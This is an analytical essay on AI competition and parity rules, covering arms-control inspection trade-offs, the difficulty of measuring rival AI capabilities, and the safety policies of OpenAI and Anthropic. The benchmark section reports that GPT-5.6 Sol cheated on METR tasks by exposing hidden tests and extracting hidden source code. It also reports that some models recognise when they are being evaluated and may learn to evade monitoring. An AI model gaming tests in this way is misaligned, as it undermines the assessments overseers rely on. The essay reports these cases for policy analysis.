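Britain's refusal is an example of what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state isn't cheating, but what it reveals may also help the other side in an arms race or a war. In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. The states divide something of value in each period, and a deal saves both the costs of arming and conflict.

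Let a be the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, k its cost, and t the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished. S is the total value that the deal saves, and δ is the weight that both states give to the next period compared with this one. A deal without inspections is possible only if

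δ[a + t(1 − a)]S ≥ δaG − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most that the arming state can expect to lose by cheating.

Suppose that δ is 0.95, which makes the whole stream of benefits worth 20. Without a deal, the two states fight a war that destroys 3 and leaves the monitoring state with 12 and the other with 5. Arming costs 0.2 per period and has a 20 per cent chance of success, after which the arming state can secure 14. S is then 3 and G is 9, so the deal holds only if the chance of detection is at least 41 per cent per period.

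If spies and satellites would catch only 10 per cent of attempts to cheat, the states need inspections. Suppose inspections raise this to 50 per cent, but what the inspectors learn would shift 1 unit from the inspected state to the inspecting state in a war. The deal still barely works, because the required detection rate rises to almost 50 per cent. If the inspectors learn enough to shift 2 units, no division of the 20 units will keep both sides in the deal, even if inspectors detect every attempt to cheat, because the inspecting state would gain too much by exploiting what it had learned.

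Coe and Vaynman show that without this leakage, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. If the monitoring state could see everything, a state that cheated would gain nothing that it couldn't have gained without a deal, and both sides would do better by avoiding the expense.

Their account of Iraq shows how one side can misread the other's refusal. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The most contested sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that ran his personal security and had hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

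Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, the United States could have assured itself of Iraq's compliance and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is a lot to attribute to one obstacle, and they assume that Washington mainly wanted to end the weapons programmes. A government that also wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to invade. The evidence that Saddam feared inspections would endanger him is stronger because it includes captured recordings of his meetings.

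In the Cold War, better technology sometimes weakened the trade-off or made it irrelevant. Talks on freezing the number of strategic weapons failed in 1964, but a similar agreement, SALT I, succeeded in 1972. By then satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission. But satellites couldn't reliably track the smaller missiles on mobile launchers that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself.

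The negotiators eventually agreed on a narrower plan that gave inspectors access to one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union might still hide some violations, but American officials judged the remaining checks good enough. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military secrets.

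Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for about 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, so the problem is not rare. But they chose the cases themselves, and knowing whether the talks succeeded could have biased their judgment of how severe each trade-off was. They reduce this risk by relying on what officials wrote at the time, although the Soviet evidence comes partly from memoirs.

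AI companies would face a similar choice under a parity rule. A rival's inspectors checking that a company had stopped training could also learn its methods, find weaknesses in its security, or discover that it was further behind than anyone thought. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that both sides trust and that reports only whether a state is complying. An outside evaluator could play this role among AI companies, but its task would be harder under a parity rule than in most arms control because it would have to compare two companies' capabilities without letting either learn much about the other.

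### Disk drives and proteins

Companies compete more often than great powers do, and their products leave better records. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner studied manufacturers of hard disk drives between 1971 and 1988. They competed to store more data in each square inch of disk, so rivals could see who was ahead from the products on sale. Firms that trailed the leader were more likely to innovate than the leader.

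This contradicts the simplest patent-race models. The disk drive industry differed from those models because no single invention ended the contest, and a firm could sell an improved product even if it wasn't the best. The AI industry has so far worked similarly, with several companies earning money from successive AI models. If that continues, a visible lead will probably encourage followers to try to catch up.

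Lerner's result is limited evidence about an AI race. A trailing firm can improve by adopting what the leader has already shown to be possible, which is easier than advancing the frontier. The firms that a leader discouraged most may have left the industry or never entered it, and a comparison of active competitors tends to miss them. Disk-drive makers also didn't endanger anyone else by hurrying, as AI developers might.

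In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied how hurrying affects the quality of research in structural biology. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit the results in a public database. The first team to publish gets most of the credit. The database records objective measures of each structure's quality, which makes the field unusually suitable for such a study.

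In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who keeps working on a project improves it but risks being beaten to publication. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them the most. In the data, structures that looked more important in advance did draw more competition, and researchers finished them faster and to a lower standard.

Structures of important proteins might be of lower quality simply because those proteins are harder to work on. To test this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. The link between importance and low quality was weaker for these scientists. If difficulty were the whole explanation, it should have been about as strong. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as their equipment or choice of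 projects.

A structural biologist often doesn't know how far a competing team has got, or even whether there is one, so the field is closer to a race with private information than the disk-drive industry was. But the study measures how many teams compete, not how evenly matched they are, so it can't show whether being evenly matched makes the rushing worse. The consequences also differ from those in AI, since another team can redo a poor protein structure later. Quality suffered less among scientists with less to gain from being first. This result bears most directly on AI, and it favours policies that shrink the winner's prize, such as the windfall clause, over rules that require developers to measure each other's capabilities.

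## How well AI developers can see each other's capabilities

AI developers can see much more of their rivals' work than most structural biologists can see of theirs. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, large data centres are hard to hide, and listed companies publish what they spend. But companies have unreleased models, and the released ones are difficult to compare.

### What rivals learn from a released model

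A rival can buy access to a model like any other customer and study its answers in bulk. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning, which competitors could otherwise use as training material. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But according to ChinaTalk, programmers using Anthropic's Claude can still see the model's actions, such as editing a file or running a test.

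Rivals can use this material to catch up as well as to judge how far behind they are. ChinaTalk attributes one campaign of 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba and says the campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks. A company that makes its models easy to assess therefore also makes them easier to copy. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar problem in arms control for states that are inspected.

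A company's public scores may understate what it can build, because they depend on which models it chooses to sell. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* argues that OpenAI once seemed to dominate METR's measurements partly because it was willing to release models that took many minutes to respond, while Anthropic and Google rarely did. CivAI only assumes that Anthropic and Google had equally capable slow models.

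### Models that stay inside the company

According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The article estimates that this makes the American lead two months longer than public releases show. That figure is a personal judgement, and the delay probably varies a lot between models.

Outsiders can't check an internal model's abilities for themselves. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic did not release it to the public. In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence credited a new mathematical proof to a "non-public Anthropic model". Anthropic would not say whether this was Claude Fable 5.2, which it launched the same day, so rivals couldn't tell whether the proof came from a model they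 could now buy or one that was still unreleased.

METR has studied internal models with the companies' help. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Fudenberg and Koh cite it on the gap between deployed and internal capabilities. A later METR report found that internal models roughly double the pace of Anthropic's AI progress, according to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news article from November 2026, which adds that many uncertainties remain. If the estimate is right, a company can pull away from its rivals for some time before the lead is visible in its products.

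### One model, several scores

Even a model that outsiders can test may not have a clear score. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the length of task the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) adds that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep running.

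In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends on how METR treats attempts that involve cheating.

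| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equivalent to a year and a half of progress if time horizons doubled every four months. Transformer reports that the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would presumably have given OpenAI a large lead. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

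The second case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle environments without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the test measures whether the player succeeds and how many actions this takes. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for the same model on two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

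| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the second harness and no reasoning than with the first harness and maximum reasoning. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could retain its reasoning and condense its conversations.

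ARC Prize reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests every company's models the same way, which a parity rule would seem to need. But a company can use its own model with every feature it has designed, so the other score may better reflect what the company can do.

Scores from different harnesses are also easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the lower score came from the Standard harness and the higher one did not. On the Standard harness, the gap between the two models was 55 percentage points rather than 92.

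Safety measures complicate comparisons further. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, most outside testers got a refusal. They could count that as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. The research firm Artificial Analysis used the older model on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its index. Testers had reason to score the same model differently depending on whether they wanted to know what Anthropic could build or what customers would get.

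### Which company is ahead

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests, which reduces the influence of any one of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on the index. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so 3 points represent about ten weeks of progress.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the index still has weaknesses. The index fits all the results together, so a model's score can change when new results arrive for other models. Developers may publish only their best results, though Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. Developers may also optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which makes those models look more capable than they are.

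In spring 2026, models from three companies were within half a point of each other in a table that Epoch AI published.

| Model | Index score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 156.1 | 153.4 to 164.0 |

The intervals are 10 to 11 points wide, or about eight months of progress. If they cover 90 or 95 per cent of the likely values, the standard deviation is roughly 3 points. All three extend much further above the score than below it, which suggests that some of the error is common to all three models. The gaps between models may therefore be more certain than the scores.

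Close competition at the top is fairly new. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. These figures count models, not companies, so a company may sometimes have replaced its own leading model.

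The lead can change often just because companies release models at different times, even if their underlying abilities never overtake each other. Suppose two equally capable developers both improve by 15 points a year. Each releases a model every 14 weeks, and their releases are seven weeks apart. Whoever released last will seem to be 2 points ahead, so the apparent lead will change every seven weeks.

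The rankings kept changing in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, run by Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Which developer leads also depends on the kind of work. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A rule would therefore have treated OpenAI as the leader if it used the overall index, but Anthropic if it used the software engineering score. The software engineering score might be the better guide to an AI race, because much AI research consists of writing software.

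Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports another example, in which Fable 5.2 beat Gemini 4 Carbon by 69.9 to 61.2 per cent on a coding test but lost to it by 51.4 to 53.9 per cent on a test of business tasks. High index scores also don't guarantee good work outside the tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

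Gaps are larger outside the leading group. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. Converting points into months is imprecise because new models raise the frontier in jumps. At 15 points a year, 8 points would take more than six months. Epoch AI compares the gap to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

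According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk estimates a lag of six to seven months, and thinks it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models, buy the same training data later at a lower price, or adopt methods that others had already shown to work. A parity rule would therefore apply mostly to companies within the United States, unless hidden progress means the international gap is smaller than it appears.

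### A rule with a three-point threshold

Errors of this size would greatly affect such a rule. Suppose two developers agree that each may compete only if it is at least 3 index points ahead. Each estimates the capability gap with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 3 points.

If the two developers are equal, each has a 16 per cent chance of believing that it is far enough ahead to compete, and the chance that at least one wrongly competes is 29 per cent. If one developer really is 3 points ahead, it stands down half the time, because its estimate is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. More accurate measurement would not change this, though it would help developers whose true lead was further from the threshold.

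These odds are for a single decision. If the developers applied the rule seven times a year, roughly as often as the lead changes hands, and their errors were independent each time, the chance of at least one wrongful entry in a year of parity would be 91 per cent. A developer would probably repeat some of its errors from one estimate to the next, which would lower that chance.

A higher threshold would prevent most of these mistakes. To reduce the 29 per cent to 5 per cent, the developers would have to require a lead of 5.9 points, or about 20 weeks of progress. That is about three times Astra's overall lead over Fable 5.1, so leading companies that followed the rule would seldom be allowed to compete.

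The rule works better when the gap between developers is larger, because measurement errors do the most harm between close rivals, as they do when states decide whether to fight. A developer with a seven-month lead, or about 8.75 points, would wrongly stand down only 3 per cent of the time.

Using one public index wouldn't solve the problem. If two developers were equally capable, errors in the index would still lead one of them to compete wrongly in 32 per cent of cases. The same error would never lead both to compete, because an error that put one developer 3 points ahead would put the other 3 points behind.

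Unreleased models bias each developer towards overestimating its position relative to its rival. Suppose two equal developers are improving at 15 points a year, and each compares its internal model, which is two months ahead of its latest public one, with its rival's public model. Both will tend to think they are 2.5 points ahead. Each will wrongly compete 43 per cent of the time, and at least one will do so 68 per cent of the time. If they were improving at 30 points a year, the gap would be 5 points, and the chance that at least one wrongly competes would rise to 94 per cent.

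A sensible company would suspect that its rival also had capabilities it hadn't revealed, and would raise its estimate of the rival accordingly. But it would have to guess how much to raise it, and a company that wanted to compete could easily guess too low.

### What would narrow the error

Better tests and better disclosure correct different errors. For the example, the table shows the chance that at least one of two equally capable developers wrongly competes if neither adjusts for the other's hidden models.

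| Internal models | Standard deviation of 3 points | Standard deviation of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, two months ahead | 68% | 60% |
| Reported to the rival | 29% | 4% |

Halving the random error in developers' estimates of each other's capabilities barely helps if internal models stay hidden. Reporting those models helps much more, and doing both nearly solves the problem. Developers would have to report a model while it was still in development, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lag in seeing a rival's progress makes secret racing profitable.

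Companies could report their best internal model's scores on an agreed set of tests. If they chose the tests themselves, they could select flattering results, as they can in public announcements. A company might also understate its progress to keep its rival from speeding up. An outside evaluator with access to the model could check for both selective reporting and understatement.

Some companies already let outsiders test their models before release. The AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 this way, according to Hindustan Times. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received much more than a competitor would see: both the final model and a version without safeguards, access to the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire from the *Frontier Risk Report*.

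METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR understood informally that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also thinks no ordinary test before release could show whether models are simply learning to evade a company's monitoring, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

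Access doesn't guarantee a precise answer either, since METR had all this material and still couldn't settle on a time horizon. Assessing models may also be getting harder. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspect they are being evaluated more often than any of its other recent models, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Even so, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. A threshold policy may need only this kind of judgement, whereas a parity rule needs a precise comparison of two companies. If a model is far from the threshold, an evaluator can make the judgement from a very rough measurement.

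Monitoring computing power would avoid the problem of models that cheat or recognise a test, but outsiders currently know little about how much goes into a particular model. Epoch AI's table gives no figure for training computation for most of the latest closed models, and it labels its estimates for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 "speculative". Those estimates imply that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation to train as GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored almost 3 points lower on the index.

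Even exact figures would leave a wide margin of error. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. If leads grow with the logarithm of that ratio, each doubling adds about three months, or 4 index points. A monitor that misjudged a company's computing power by a factor of two would therefore be wrong by more than the rule's threshold. It could more easily check that a company had stopped a large training run, because it could do so without estimating how good the resulting model would have been.

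## The rules AI developers have written about their rivals

The rules AI companies have written about their rivals are much vaguer than a three-point threshold. The best-known rule is in the Charter, a short statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

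This goes further than a parity rule, which doesn't require a developer to help its rival. The trigger also differs, since it depends on how close the rival is to AGI rather than on how the two developers compare.

Whether an equally capable rival could trigger the promise depends on how one reads it. Suppose two equal developers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. If the trigger is the rival's chance of succeeding at all, both developers are at the threshold. If it is the rival's chance of succeeding before OpenAI, the figure is 37.5 per cent, and an equal rival's chance could never exceed 50 per cent.

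On the first reading, two equal developers that made the same promise could each have to stop and help the other. They would then need to agree on which of them builds the system, the same problem equal rivals face in the game of chicken.

The trigger is also very sensitive to forecasts. If a project's rate of success is constant and gives it a 50 per cent chance of succeeding within two years, halving that rate lowers the chance to 29 per cent and doubling it raises the chance to 75 per cent. Two people whose estimates of the speed of AI research differ modestly could therefore disagree about whether the promise applies.

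The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and whether it was safety-conscious. OpenAI also argues there that it has to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, which gives it a reason to decide that a rival doesn't meet these conditions.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, do not mention stepping aside, according to Desmarais (2026) in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. She concludes that OpenAI will no longer do so. That may be a fair reading of the company's intentions, but the Charter was still on its website in June 2026.

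OpenAI does not seem to have stopped competing with Anthropic, the most obvious candidate. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race, and OpenAI was still competing with it two months later. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not yet close enough to AGI, and outsiders could not easily disprove this.

### Rules that depend on a lead or a release

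Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

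Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

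Under a looser condition in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its strictest category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model presumably no longer meets that test once a rival offers the same ability, so a competitor's release could loosen Meta's rule too.

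| Rule | Trigger | What the company must know about rivals | Who judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | Their values and their chance of success | OpenAI | It stops competing and helps |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Inadequate safeguards and a significant lead | How far behind they are | Anthropic | It pauses |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | What the system can do and how well they guard it | OpenAI | It may relax its requirements |
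| Google DeepMind's framework | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Their safeguards | Google DeepMind | It may not adopt its own in full |

Under the Charter, a rival that is about to build AGI is a reason to withdraw. The lead condition in Anthropic's policy is the reverse of a parity rule, because it makes a rival of about equal capability a reason to carry on.

Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Charter would work well together if one developer had a large lead. If the leader followed Anthropic's policy and the laggard followed the Charter, the leader would pause when its safeguards fell short, and the laggard would help it instead of overtaking it. This stops working when the two are nearly equal, because the leader no longer has to pause and it is unclear who should help whom.

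A lead condition also limits how long a pause can last. Suppose "significant" means three months. A company five months ahead could pause for two months before the condition lapsed, assuming its rivals kept their usual pace. A company with the median lead on Epoch AI's index, about seven weeks, would not have to pause.

Anthropic's condition limits restraint to cases where there is a clear leader, which has the least to lose by holding back because it is likely to win anyway. The condition doesn't cover races between equally capable rivals, where the danger was greatest in the more decisive version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

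The rule about rivals' releases needs less information, because anyone can test a publicly released system. But companies know less about each other's safeguards than about each other's products. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* complained that the company was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents a race all the way to the bottom, but OpenAI's minimum safeguards still depend on those of the least careful developer with a dangerous system.

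### Why companies don't promise to stop

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defends conditional restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

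Amodei also thinks a successful company can pull others towards safer behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that followed a rule against competing with equally capable rivals would give up some of this influence whenever a rival caught up.

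The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the Race to the Top still works from second place, as Amodei concedes, which makes it a weaker argument for leading. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be safe, or how Anthropic would find out if it can't. He would like Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to stopping at all or only to stopping while other developers continue.

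Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects all conditions on slowing down, arguing that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever competitors do. He is among those who want companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against.

The value of a unilateral stop, like the dispute over the stag hunt, depends largely on whether rivals would build the same system anyway. If they would, stopping is useful mainly for persuading governments and other companies to act.

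### Amodei's waiting period

In the November essay, Amodei moves from company policy to law. He proposes five principles for US legislation:

- Companies would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
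- After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models.
- An agency would set thresholds of capability and block models that passed them without adequate safeguards.

The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. Häggström quotes Amodei as proposing a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Work on safety and security would probably be exempt. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the process from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for models that advance the frontier.

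A fixed wait slows development more as AI research gets faster. The table shows the effect if a developer makes no progress while it waits.

| Time needed to build the next model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12% slower | 38% slower | 47% slower |
| 30 days | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |
| 10 days | 58% slower | 86% slower | 90% slower |

A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of AI systems a year, and a 14-day wait would allow 26, however quickly the systems could design their successors. The actual slowdown would be smaller, since people and older models could continue research during the wait.

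Häggström considers the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if it takes six generations of self-improving models to reach the point of no return, Anthropic's wait would add 84 days and the statutory version 12 to 18 months. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same.

None of the five principles requires a company to know how capable its rivals are, because the law would apply to every company. But the law would have to define "significantly greater" capability, and someone would have to check what companies do with models that only they can see, which is presumably the embedded evaluators' job. Mowshowitz reports that the companies that have already promised such access aren't granting all of it, because they have intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and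 security applies here too.

He also doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to get around them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's AI law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

American law would not bind Chinese developers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that this makes pacing impossible. Based on the figures in the table, a 60- to 90-day wait could slow American companies by 38 to 47 per cent at roughly today's pace. If Chinese developers didn't slow down, they would close a seven-month gap in about 15 to 19 months. They probably would slow down somewhat, because they learn a lot from American models. Amodei proposes to keep restricting exports to China while seeking coordination on safety, and he thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

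Other critics think his plan allows too much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity measure

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". OpenAI argues that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

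Under Altman and Brockman's second principle, developers could pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that more cautious developers don't fall behind.

Unlike the Charter, this proposal does not ask any developer to step aside for another. Altman and Brockman write that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they agree on standards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI, unlike Amodei, does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea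 whose details will matter a lot.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options.

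The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If those figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 to 45 per cent. Strong mathematical and cybersecurity skills emerged during this seemingly small improvement.

OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for the measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that better prediction drives the general intelligence of these models, and that other methods mostly harness it. The measure would work whether people or AI systems did the research. Although he doesn't stress this, a company can also measure perplexity during training, long before release, so honest reporting would reveal some of the progress that rivals can't see in products.

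Mint's *Explained* quotes four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. The first is that developers use different training data and test texts, which makes their scores hard to compare. The scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 1,000, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8, a gap as large as the whole improvement since GPT-3.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but not the differences in data.

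Perplexity also doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about, and it misses progress made after the initial training. Reasoning step by step, for example, makes a model much more capable but does not improve its perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight models with the same underlying perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier (with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent). If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at best roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap pushed developers to put all their effort into other methods.

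The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor, because some of any text is unpredictable. Suppose a regulator set a limit of 0.75 for models that now score 0.80. If the floor is 0.70, developers could remove half of the remaining avoidable error before they reached the limit. If the floor is 0.50, they could remove only a sixth. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring large jumps in intelligence, so the same limit could be strict or lax depending on where the floor is.

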